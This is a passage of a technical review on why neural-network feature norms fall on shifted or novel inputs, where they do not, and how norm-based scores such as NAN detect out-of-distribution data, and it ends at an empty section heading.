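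### Unfamiliar inputs in the nullspace

The nullspace of a matrix is the set of directions that it maps to zero. In the fox example, the third entry of φ lies in the nullspace of W. *Don't forget the nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that classifiers fail on new domains because the test data lie in the nullspace of the features the network learned from source data. The paper reports this failure on five data sets, including rotated digits, camera-trap photographs and ImageNet-R.

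This is close to Kang and colleagues' explanation, but it concerns accuracy more directly. Idnani and colleagues also intervened by projecting the features in intermediate layers onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy and discarding the rest. This consistently improved performance on the new domains.

The improvement shows that the discarded part was harmful. Removing it would have changed nothing if the next layer had blocked it completely, but a layer that is only close to low rank lets some of it through. Suppose W in the fox example also multiplies the third entry of φ by 0.1 and adds the result to the first output. The source picture still gives (0, 6, 8), but the shifted one gives (0.87, 3, 4). Setting the third entry of φ to 0 removes the 0.87, which the later layers would never receive from a source picture.

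An orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector, and in the example it shortens φ from 10 to 5. So a change that shortens intermediate features can raise accuracy on shifted data, which would be hard to explain if short features themselves caused the lost accuracy. However, the last feature vector might not get shorter, because later layers can lengthen their inputs.

### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

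Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, under certain conditions, the norm of a layer's features equals the highest logit of a classifier hidden in that layer. This explanation does not depend on rank.

For any one input, a ReLU network is linear, because each neuron either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs 0. Without biases, the logits are therefore a matrix times the activations of any chosen layer. For the last feature vector, this matrix is the head's weight matrix. For earlier layers, it also depends on which later neurons the input activates. Park and colleagues replace every entry of the matrix with its sign, +1 or −1, to get the hidden classifier. Its score for a class is the sum of the activations with a plus sign minus the sum of those with a minus sign.

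Suppose a layer has four neurons, with the signs (+, +, −, −) for dog and (−, −, +, +) for cat.

| Activations | Hidden score for dog | Hidden score for cat | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0, 0) | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In the first row, every active neuron has a plus sign for dog and every inactive one has a minus sign. Nothing is subtracted from the dog score, so it equals the sum of the activations. Park and colleagues argue that training produces this match between activations and signs, and they prove that the sum then equals the hidden classifier's highest score. If training also makes classifiers more confident on familiar inputs, as earlier theory suggests, familiar inputs will have larger sums.

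The result concerns the sum of the activations (the ℓ₁ norm), not their Euclidean length. The two usually rise together, but not always. The vectors (5, 0, 0, 0) and (1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25) have the same sum, but the first has twice the Euclidean length.

The match between activations and signs is also least certain for unfamiliar inputs, which are the inputs the explanation is about. The sum is always at least as large as any hidden score, and the difference can grow with the number of neurons whose activity does not match the sign. In the third row of the table, the hidden classifier has low confidence, but the sum is larger than for the clear picture of a dog. Low hidden confidence therefore implies a small norm only if the unfamiliar input activates a pattern of neurons that roughly fits one of the trained classes.

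Park and colleagues checked the first part of this argument on a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. During training, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more confident, the activations and signs matched more closely, and the gap between the norm and the highest hidden score shrank.

They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of label and tested whether the feature norm could separate CIFAR-10 from other data sets, such as street-view house numbers and textures. The unfamiliar images in this test therefore came from classes not in CIFAR-10.

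| Training labels | Separates novel inputs from training images | Also works for new CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object classes | Yes | Yes |
| One class per image, with altered copies of it | Yes | Yes |
| One class per image, without copies | Yes | No |
| Two classes assigned at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | No |

Training images get larger feature norms whenever the network has to tell them apart, even if the labels are meaningless. New CIFAR-10 images also get larger norms, but only when the images within each training class have something in common. The norm therefore depends on which similarities and differences the network had to learn for the training task, not on familiarity in general.

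The same paper found that with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the overall feature norm fell during training, but familiar images still had larger norms than unfamiliar ones. It therefore rules out the simpler explanation that training just keeps lengthening the features of source images because this lowers the loss.

### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that networks detect novel objects mainly through the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Its starting point is that a low maximum logit is a good indicator of a novel class. A network trained only on cats, dogs and horses has neurons that respond to their ears, muzzles and coats. A picture of a bus activates few of these neurons, so no class gets a high logit and the feature vector is short.

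A network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1 for pictures from those six classes, and about 6 for pictures from the other four. The feature norm is lower for novel classes because fewer features respond strongly.

Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features describe the object or the background, using pictures in which people had marked the object's outline. They trained a network on eight classes, including birds, dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses, as novel classes. They then heavily blurred the object in pictures of the trained classes, left the background sharp, and compared each feature's activation before and after the blurring.

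A feature whose activation fell was a presence feature, because it responds to something in the object, and a feature whose activation rose was an absence feature. Each feature adds its activation times its weight to a class's logit. The familiarity hypothesis predicts that novel objects lower the logit mostly through presence features with positive weights, and to some extent through absence features with negative weights.

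In the novel picture with the lowest maximum logit, presence features with positive weights accounted for 6.23 of the drop from the average familiar picture, or about 83%. Absence features with negative weights accounted for 1.11, and the two other combinations for 0.18 together. Across all 857 novel pictures, presence features with positive weights also accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

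The blurring left the object's outline visible, so the test may have missed features that respond only to shape. The result still supports the view that the network loses evidence about the object, not just about its surroundings.

The hypothesis also predicts when detection should fail. The novel pictures that the network scored as least novel activated the positive presence features more strongly than the average familiar picture did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this problem a "familiarity trap", in which the network assigns a novel class to a similar trained one with high confidence.

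The evidence is more limited for shifted inputs from trained classes. Blurring an object lowers the logit of its own class on average, so familiar objects can lose familiar features too. A pencil sketch of a dog might similarly have the right ears but no fur. But Dietterich and Guyer chose the blur because it removes most of the object's content, and a sketch, a rotated view or a new background may remove much less.

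### Graphs with rewired edges

Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, looked for the same pattern in networks that classify graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The average activation and feature norm were lower on shifted data than on training data in three tests, two with artificial graphs and one with sentences represented as graphs.

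They also varied the size of the shift by replacing different proportions of the edges with random ones. As the proportion rose, both feature norms and accuracy fell. The networks' weight matrices had a few large singular values and many small ones, as Kang and colleagues' explanation requires.

Random rewiring can also make a graph's label incorrect. Each artificial graph is labeled by which of three small patterns it contains, and deleting an edge may break that pattern. Some of the lost accuracy is then unavoidable, whatever happens to the norm. The parallel decline in accuracy and feature norm is also based on averages at different levels of rewiring, so it does not show that graphs with shorter feature vectors are misclassified more often than others with the same amount of rewiring.

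Qiu and colleagues then tried two ways of using the norm. The first, like AFN, added a term to ordinary training that rewards long feature vectors. The second used a separate network to select the part of each graph that the classifier sees, and rewarded it for selecting parts with long feature vectors. The table gives percentage accuracy for the first two data sets. For the third, which concerns drug molecules, it gives the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

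| Training method | Coloured digits | Twitter sentiment | Drug activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.8 | 57.0 | 67.4 |
| Ordinary training, norm reward | 27.3 | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| Selected parts, no norm reward | 49.6 | 58.4 | 76.6 |
| Selected parts, norm reward | 55.3 | 59.6 | 80.5 |

Rewarding long feature vectors in ordinary training made almost no difference, but the same reward helped on all three data sets when it guided which parts of the input graph were selected. This suggests that the norm carried some information about which parts of a graph resemble the training data, and that lengthening the vectors did little to improve the predictions. However, most of the improvement on the coloured digits and drug molecules came from selecting parts of the graph at all, and other components of the method also contribute.

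### Telling the explanations apart

The low-rank and familiarity explanations make different predictions about a single layer. The rank-one layer turns both the shifted fox's vector, (4, 3, 8.7), and the vector (4, 3, 0) into (0, 3, 4). It shortens the first from 10 to 5 because that vector points in the wrong direction. The second points in the right direction and keeps its length, but that length was only 5 to begin with because some familiar features are weaker. Measuring both |φ| and the share passed on at every layer would show which of these happens, and where.

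The same network can have both misdirected and missing features. If one layer removes the part of a vector that points in an unfamiliar direction, the neurons in the next layer receive less input and fewer of them respond. Misdirected features in the middle of the network would then appear as missing features at the end. Kang and colleagues found the loss of overlap at a chosen layer, while Dietterich and Guyer counted active features in the last layer, so their findings do not conflict.

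Some evidence suggests that signs of unfamiliarity also appear in parts of the feature vector that have little effect on the class scores. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split the feature vector according to the singular directions of the head's weights. They found that the components with the least influence on the class scores were better at distinguishing unfamiliar data. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the large variance in a network's main feature directions hides signs of a shift in the remaining ones. This would be expected if unfamiliar features lie partly outside the directions that the network uses. It is compatible with Dietterich and Guyer's hypothesis about why the highest logit works as a detector, but it means that features can contain signs of novelty that don't show up in the highest logit.

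The hidden-classifier explanation is harder to compare with the others because it relates the norm to confidence but doesn't explain why confidence is low on unfamiliar inputs. Low-rank weights or missing features could each lower it. The explanation does predict that the norm should stop tracking confidence when activations no longer match the signs for any class. Sorting shifted images by the size of that mismatch could test this.

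A separate experiment could test the role of the biases by training two networks on the same images, one with equal class frequencies and one with 80% of the images from a single class, and applying the same shift to both. If the biases increasingly determine the predictions as features shrink, the second network should increasingly misclassify images as the common class. If the errors come mainly from a misleading cue, such as a lake behind a landbird, the network should instead predict the class associated with that cue.

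The evidence also differs in the kind of input it covers. Park and colleagues' comparisons of norms and Dietterich and Guyer's counts of active features cover only novel classes. They help explain why a network trained only on cats, dogs and horses gives a rabbit a short feature vector. Kang, Idnani and Qiu and their colleagues measured shifted inputs from trained classes, so their results are directly relevant to Xu and colleagues' claim. They support its first part, that shifted inputs often have shorter features. But in the low-rank and nullspace explanations, the vector is short because the features no longer fit the weights.

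## Cases where the feature norm does not fall

Many unfamiliar inputs get short feature vectors, but some get vectors as long as those of training images, or longer. These exceptions limit what a developer can infer from a norm in the usual range. The simplest way to produce one is to take an ordinary picture of a familiar object and multiply all its pixel values by larger and larger numbers.

### Along a ray from the origin

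Multiplying a picture x by a factor t moves it along the straight line that starts at the all-black picture and passes through x. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every x, a ReLU network becomes nearly certain of some class once t is large enough.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. Inputs that switch on the same neurons form a region, and within each region the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region can therefore never return to it, because the region would then have to contain the stretch in between. So the ray crosses only finitely many regions and stays in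 the last one forever. In that region, the feature vector is

f(t x) = t p + q

where p and q are vectors that no longer change with t. Unless p is zero, the feature norm ends up growing in proportion to t. The logits also grow linearly:

logit of class k = t (wₖ · p) + (wₖ · q + bₖ)

The class with the largest wₖ · p eventually has the largest logit, and its margin over the other classes grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part in any region. This condition would fail, for example, in a region where every feature is 0, because every class's linear part would then be 0. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for trained networks.

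Suppose a picture of a cat has the feature vector (3t − 2, t + 1) for every t above ⅔, and the head uses the first entry as the dog logit and the second as the cat logit.

| Factor t | Feature vector | Feature norm | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | Cat, 73% |
| 2 | (4, 3) | 5.0 | Dog, 73% |
| 10 | (28, 11) | 30.1 | Dog, nearly 100% |

The picture shows the same cat throughout. As the feature vector gets longer, the network's prediction changes to the wrong label, and then its confidence in that label increases.

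Dividing all the logits by a constant temperature doesn't help, because the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit. But Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training inputs, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data.

### Why photographs are different

Pixel values have an upper limit. If the brightest pixel in the cat picture is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scaling factor t cannot exceed 1.25, and at that point the network still classifies the picture as a cat. Hein and colleagues note that, because of this limit, their theorem does not directly apply to images. Kang and colleagues' theorem about shrinking outputs assumes inputs of limited length. Rotating a digit changes the direction of its list of pixel values and leaves the length nearly unchanged, whereas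 moving along a ray changes only the length.

The same network can therefore show both effects. Suppose a familiar picture has a feature norm of 10, and an unfamiliar picture with equally large pixel values has a norm of 0.5 because the weights pass on little of it. If we ignore the biases, the norm is proportional to t, so the unfamiliar picture reaches a norm of 10 when t is 20. Poorly matched weights only slow the norm's growth along the ray.

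Hein and colleagues looked for the smallest factor by which they had to scale random noise images for a network to classify them with 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled images back to the allowed range and counted how many the network still classified with more than 95% confidence. They compared ordinary networks with networks also trained to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. SVHN is a dataset of house-number images from Street View, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

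| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, trained on noise | Confident after clipping, ordinary | Confident after clipping, trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

So the limit on pixel values does not by itself keep confidence low. But the clipped images are extreme, with about 88% of the values set to the maximum at the median factor for CIFAR-10. On milder, smoothed noise, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on new CIFAR-10 images. Its confidence fell, as Kang and colleagues' results would suggest, but stayed far above the 10% it would have if it gave all ten classes equal probabilities. These experiments measured confidence but not feature norms, so they test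 only the theorem's conclusion.

The noise training worked well within the allowed range and did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10. But even these networks became confident when the factor was large enough, and Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem.

### Inputs designed to fit the weights

An adversary can increase the feature norm while keeping the input within the allowed range. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. The altered digits had larger activations than the originals in every layer, and the outputs moved away from the optimal constant solution. These inputs still belong to the trained classes, so they are counterexamples to the idea that shifted inputs fail because their feature norms are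 small.

Kang and colleagues suggest that an adversarial change makes the input align better with the weights. The effect on a single neuron can be large. Suppose the neuron is connected to all 784 pixels of a digit, each weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and each pixel changes by 0.1 up or down. If an adversary chooses every change to have the same sign as its weight, the neuron's sum rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. If the signs are random, as in random noise, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by only about 0.14.

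Hein and colleagues found the same reversal in confidence. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 100% on adversarially altered test images. If we pick one unaltered and one altered image at random, the unaltered one has the higher confidence only 3.4% of the time. An alarm that flags low confidence would therefore flag the unaltered images first.

Kang and colleagues' other exception, which involves no adversary, comes from networks they trained to estimate people's ages from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs shortened the features in the layer they measured, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, lengthened them. The networks also predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise added more of a familiar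 cue, which would lengthen the features for the same reason that a large lake can lengthen the features of a misclassified landbird. However, these networks predicted a number instead of a class.

### The last block and the blocks before it

The norm can also fall in one part of a network but not in another. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Yu, Shin and colleagues, compares norms after each block, or group of layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images often activated the last block about as strongly as familiar ones. The block before it separated familiar from unfamiliar images much better.

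Their norm is not the length of a single feature vector. Each block outputs several channels, and each channel is a grid of activations. The measure is

block norm = average over channels of √(sum of squared positive activations in the channel)

Yu and colleagues chose a block without using any unfamiliar images. They cut each training image into nine squares and shuffled them, which destroys the object but keeps its colours and textures. For every block, they divided the feature norm of the original image by that of its shuffled copy, and they picked the block with the highest average ratio. It was the second-to-last block in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and the third-to-last in VGG-11. In two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and MobileNetV3, it was the last block, so the last block is not always the worst.

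They then set a threshold on the chosen block's norm that accepts 95% of familiar images. In ResNet-18, this threshold accepted 7.1% of street-view house numbers, compared with 30.5% for a widely used score based on the logits. It did worse on photographs of places, accepting 62.5% compared with 43.7% for the logit-based score. Nearly all of these test images come from novel classes, so the results do not show whether an earlier block can identify misclassified images of trained classes.

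Another experiment shows that the last block's norm was part of the problem. Yu and colleagues replaced this norm with the chosen block's norm when computing the logits. With the highest class probability as the detector, this change reduced the share of unfamiliar images that ResNet-18 accepted from 50.6% to 35.6%.

Yu and colleagues think the last block is overconfident because the training loss pushes the network towards a probability of 1 for every training image, which requires large features. They add that the complexity of an image also affects its norm. Early blocks respond to edges, so a cluttered photograph of an unfamiliar room has a large norm there and a smaller one in deeper blocks, which respond to objects. House numbers are simple images, and their norms are low in every block except the last. The best block is therefore deep enough not to respond to clutter but early enough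 to avoid the overconfidence.

Yu and colleagues' third explanation is the order of operations. A ResNet block adds its result to its input. They argue that if the result has just passed through a ReLU, it has no negative values, so the addition can only increase the norm. In the standard ResNet, though, the last ReLU comes after the addition, so the argument does not exactly fit that design. The order does seem to matter in practice. When they moved the convolution to the end of each block, the average share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 25.7% to 21.0%. Results improved on four of the six test sets and worsened on the other two.

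This differs from Kang and colleagues' finding that shrinkage becomes stronger in deeper layers. But they mostly rotated digits and added noise to photographs, and they measured the signal right after multiplication by a weight matrix. Yu and colleagues measured whole blocks, including what the additions had carried forward from earlier blocks.

### What layer normalisation does to length

Layer normalisation is an architectural change that prevents unlimited growth. It takes the entries of a single vector, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Like batch normalisation, it then applies a learned scale γ and offset β to each entry.

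The vector (1, 2, 3, 6), for example, has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer turns it into (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60), which has length 2. If we ignore the small constant that prevents division by zero, the vectors (10, 20, 30, 60) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6) give the same output. With these settings, every output has length √d, where d is the number of entries. If such a layer came directly before the head, all images would have the same feature norm, so we could not use the norm to detect a distribution shift.

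Layer normalisation removes differences in length between vectors but keeps most differences in direction. If an unfamiliar input produces a short vector, normalisation restores the standard length, but the vector can still point in a direction for which the next layer's weights give a small output. This may be why Kang and colleagues also found shrinking features in networks with layer normalisation.

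Along a ray, if the vector entering the normalisation layer is t p + q, the normalised output approaches the normalised version of p as t grows, because q matters less and less. The outputs of all later layers therefore approach constants too. In a finite fully connected network, the output is bounded for all inputs, because the normalised vector has limited length and the later weights can amplify it only by a limited amount. But this bound depends on the trained weights, which could be very large.

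Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, prove a bound that depends only on the training data and the network's design. They consider infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained with squared error until training converges, with ReLU or similar activations. Earlier theory shows that the average prediction of such a network, taken over its random starting weights, is a weighted sum over the training inputs:

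average prediction at x = sum of aᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)

The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how similarly the outputs for x and xᵢ respond to small changes in the weights, and the training data determine the coefficients aᵢ. Without layer normalisation, Θ(x, xᵢ) can grow without limit as x gets longer, and Ziomek and colleagues prove that for some training sets the predictions do too. With one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) never exceeds a constant C. Θ(x, xᵢ) therefore cannot exceed C either, so the sum is bounded.

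The bound in the paper contains the square root of the largest training label, which cannot be right in general. Multiplying all labels by 100 multiplies the prediction by 100 but would raise that bound only tenfold. Following the steps of the proof gives

|average prediction| ≤ n × C × (largest |label|) / λ

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between them. The correction does not affect the main result, which is that the bound is finite for every input.

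The proof depends on how the network was trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that among weights that fit the training data equally well, some can produce arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation. Ordinary training still gave the expected result when they fitted small finite networks, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, to points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the network's output continued in a straight line without layer normalisation, but soon levelled off with at least one such layer.

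A classifier with bounded outputs can still be confident. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the logits gives a probability of 99.995%, and a bound that grows with the number of training examples may allow much larger gaps. Layer normalisation therefore rules out the unlimited growth that Hein and colleagues describe, but it does not guarantee that a classifier is uncertain about unfamiliar inputs.

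### Concentrated activations in language models

In language models, researchers have looked for signs of difficulty in how a vector's entries share its length. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied the last hidden state, the vector from which a language model predicts the next word. It has the same position as the feature vector of an image classifier. They measured how concentrated its activations are:

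top-k energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of entries) / (sum of squares of all entries)

The vectors (4, 3, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both have norm 5. The largest quarter of the entries (here, one entry) holds 64% of the energy in the first vector and 25% in the second. The first vector is therefore sparser, even though the norms are equal. Multiplying either vector by 10 changes its norm but not its top-k energy.

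Jin and colleagues tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and varied the difficulty of the task in four ways:

- They compared mathematics problems of different difficulty, including 500 problems in five levels and 10,000 others with finer ratings.
- They raised the number of answer options in multiple-choice questions from 10 to 15 and then 20 by adding plausible wrong answers.
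- They gave the models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training.
- They lengthened the text that came with a reasoning question, from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

In all four cases, the harder version produced a sparser last hidden state on average. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, contradictory passages raised the share of energy in the top 10% of entries by about 5 percentage points. In the long-text test, the difference appeared mainly in the final layers.

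The pattern is much weaker for single questions, and Jin and colleagues describe it as clear only for whole data sets. They report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the 10,000 mathematics problems, but with that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a value. Sparsity would then account for only about 5% of the variation in difficulty. The four tests are also not fully separate, because extra answer options make the prompt longer, and longer prompts can themselves produce sparser states.

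Despite the paper's title, its September 2026 version mainly studies difficulty, which differs from distribution shift because a hard problem may closely resemble many training problems and an easy question may be in an unfamiliar style. In a smaller experiment that tests familiarity more directly, Jin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts linked by logical rules. Its hidden states first became sparser, then denser as the model mastered the training data, but they stayed comparatively sparse for unfamiliar inputs.

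The language-model results resemble Dietterich and Guyer's finding that unfamiliar images activate fewer features. But a vector with fewer active features isn't necessarily shorter, because the remaining features can be stronger. Sparsity may be a sign of unfamiliarity in language models, as a low norm is in some image classifiers, but sparsity and norm are different properties. Since top-k energy ignores length, these results neither support nor contradict the claim that shifted inputs have short feature vectors.

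### Training on a single domain

A network may lack the features that would reveal a shift. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call this domain-sensitivity collapse. It affects networks whose training images all come from one visual setting, such as satellite pictures or tissue slides. The images share a general look, which does not help to tell one class from another. Nothing in training preserves the features that encode this look, and regularisation tends to remove them. Most of the remaining variation in the features lies in the few directions that separate the classes.

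Yang and colleagues measured how many directions remain with the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−sum of λᵢ log λᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the share of the features' total variance along direction i. If ten directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is 10, and if one direction has nearly all of it, the effective rank is close to 1. The feature vectors in their ResNet-50s had 2,048 entries. On six of eight data sets, the effective rank was 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes. On the other two, pictures of rocks and pictures of waste, which vary a lot within each class, it was about 62 and 13 times the number of classes, respectively.

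Low-rank weights can hide a shift, even though Kang and colleagues' explanation for short features also starts from them. To see how both can happen, suppose one entry of the feature vector separates the classes, another responds to the visual setting, and training has weakened the second entry to 5% of its original strength. Familiar images have the vector (10, 0).

| Unfamiliar image | Vector before weakening | Vector after weakening | Norm after weakening |
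|---|---|---|---|
| Activates the class feature strongly | (10, 8) | (10, 0.4) | 10.0 |
| Activates the class feature weakly | (3, 9.5) | (3, 0.5) | 3.0 |

The second image gets a short feature vector, as Kang and colleagues would expect. The first image's vector is almost indistinguishable from a familiar image's in both length and direction. Yang and colleagues prove that scores based on logits or on distances between feature vectors become insensitive in conditions like the first image's, where unfamiliar inputs look familiar in the class directions and there is little variation in the other directions. They did not test the feature norm alone, but it would also fail in such a case.

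With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, some standard detectors in the experiments also accepted more than half of the images from completely different domains. But some signal remained on the six data sets with severe collapse, where images from other domains had more energy outside the class directions than familiar images did in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to reproduce features from DINOv2, an image model trained on many domains. They first removed the feature directions that separate the classes. With this training, the share of images from other domains that three distance-based detectors accepted fell by 11 to 13 percentage points, averaged over the eight data sets. With DINOv2's own features, the detector accepted only 1.1% of images from other domains but 81.2% of images from new classes within the same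 domain.

These tests show that a network can lose its ability to detect a change of setting. However, all the unfamiliar images in the tests belong to novel classes, so the tests do not measure how often the network misclassifies trained classes in the new setting.

### Norms from different networks

Even when unfamiliar inputs have shorter features, no fixed number separates short features from long ones. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) measured the average feature norm of training images at the onset of neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the feature vectors of each class gather around a single point. The table compares a plain network with five hidden layers and a ResNet-20.

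| Training data | Plain network | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.05 | 5.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.90 | 1.52 |

A norm of 1.5 would be normal for the ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, high for the plain network trained on the same images, and very low for the ResNet-20 trained on digits. A single factor per architecture can't correct for this, because ResNet-20's norm is 5.6 times the plain network's on MNIST but only 1.2 times on Fashion-MNIST.

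Repeated runs of the same network on the same data set gave similar norms, with a standard deviation below 8% of the mean. Other training choices also affected the norm. Changing the optimiser raised ResNet-20's norm on MNIST from 5.87 to 7.47. Replacing the ReLU in the plain network with another activation function gave norms of up to 3.26, although part of that difference comes from a looser definition of collapse for some functions. The plain network's values for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also based on a looser definition than the other four values in the table.

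These numbers are not typical of ordinary classifiers, because Rupa trained each network with cross-entropy for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and then switched to squared error to cause the collapse. In the plain network on MNIST, the average norm fell from about 27 early in training to 1.06 at collapse, while accuracy on the training images was 100% almost throughout. Two saved copies of the same network can therefore differ 25-fold in feature norm and still classify the training images equally well. A developer who wants to judge whether a deployed network's features are short has to compare them with those the same copy produces for held-out source images.

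## Using feature norms to catch failures in deployment

People who run a classifier on new data usually have no labels to check its predictions against. But the network already computes a feature vector for every input, so recording the vector's length takes almost no extra computation. An operator could use that length to flag suspicious inputs one at a time, to estimate accuracy over a whole batch, or to make the classifier abstain when it is likely to be wrong. These uses need different evidence, because a score that helps detect unfamiliar inputs may still be of little use for identifying wrong predictions.

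### A threshold on the norm

The simplest detector flags every input whose feature norm is below a threshold. The operator can set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of held-out source images have norms above it, which fixes the false alarm rate on ordinary inputs at 5%. The operator still has to measure how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches.

Researchers usually report two figures, the AUROC and the false-positive rate. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. It is 50% for a detector that guesses and 100% for a perfect one. The false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that score above a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, so a detector that guesses has a rate of 95%. "Positive" here means "accepted as familiar", so a false positive is a missed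 detection, not a false alarm.

Park and colleagues, who related the norm to the confidence of a hidden classifier, use the sum of the activations instead of the Euclidean length. They argue that this sum overlooks one sign of familiarity, which is that a familiar image leaves many neurons silent. Their negative-aware norm (NAN) takes those neurons into account:

NAN = (sum of activations) / (number of neurons with an activation above 0)

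After a ReLU, NAN is the average activation of the active neurons. In the earlier example, the plain sum was larger for the unfamiliar pattern (2, 2, 2, 2) than for the clear picture of a dog, (3, 2, 0, 0). NAN is 2 for the unfamiliar pattern and 2.5 for the dog, so the dog correctly scores higher.

Park and colleagues found that familiar images activate fewer neurons than unfamiliar ones. Dietterich and Guyer seemed to find the opposite, but they counted only activations above 1, while NAN counts every activation above 0. Both findings can hold because an unfamiliar image can activate many neurons weakly but few strongly.

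The table shows results for two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and tested on the same four collections of unfamiliar images: one of plants, two of scenes and one of textures. All the images come from novel classes. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is close to the highest logit when one class dominates.

| Network | Score | AUROC (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
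|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Sum of activations | 58.0 | 95.2 |
| Park and colleagues | Highest class probability | 86.9 | 50.1 |
| Park and colleagues | Energy | 90.4 | 39.6 |
| Park and colleagues | NAN | 92.3 | 31.6 |
| Zöngür and colleagues | Highest class probability | 81.4 | 63.2 |
| Zöngür and colleagues | Energy | 86.2 | 58.4 |
| Zöngür and colleagues | Activation subspaces | 96.7 | 15.1 |

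The plain sum was hardly better than guessing on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, it reached an AUROC of 92.4%, only slightly below NAN's 94.9%. A plain norm threshold that works well on one network can therefore be useless on another, so an operator has to test it on the network being deployed. NAN did worse than some other detectors on textures, accepting 43.5% of the images, compared with 11.6% for a detector based on distances to clusters of training features.

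The activation-subspace method of Zöngür and colleagues divides the feature vector into a part that strongly affects the class scores and a part that hardly does. For the first part, it computes the energy after adjusting the activations to make familiar and unfamiliar inputs easier to separate. For the second, it ignores length and measures how closely the direction matches those of a random tenth of the training images. The final score combines the two. The method still accepted 52.6% of images from novel classes that resemble the trained ones.

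The two detectors were tested on different networks, so the table does not show that this method halves NAN's false-positive rate. Park and colleagues trained their network with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class, while Zöngür and colleagues used a publicly available network. Although the networks have the same design and the test collections are the same, the energy score accepted 39.6% of the unfamiliar images on one network and 58.4% on the other. A fair comparison would test both detectors on the same network.

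There is better evidence that the size of the activations carries useful information that their direction does not. Park and colleagues took a detector that measures the distance from a feature vector to its nearest neighbours in the training data, normally after rescaling all vectors to the same length. Dividing this distance by NAN lowered the detector's false-positive rate on ImageNet from 44.4% to 29.3%. NAN alone had a rate of 31.6%, so both parts of the combined score help. NAN also needs no class labels or stored training images, which makes it convenient when an operator has only the network.

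### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

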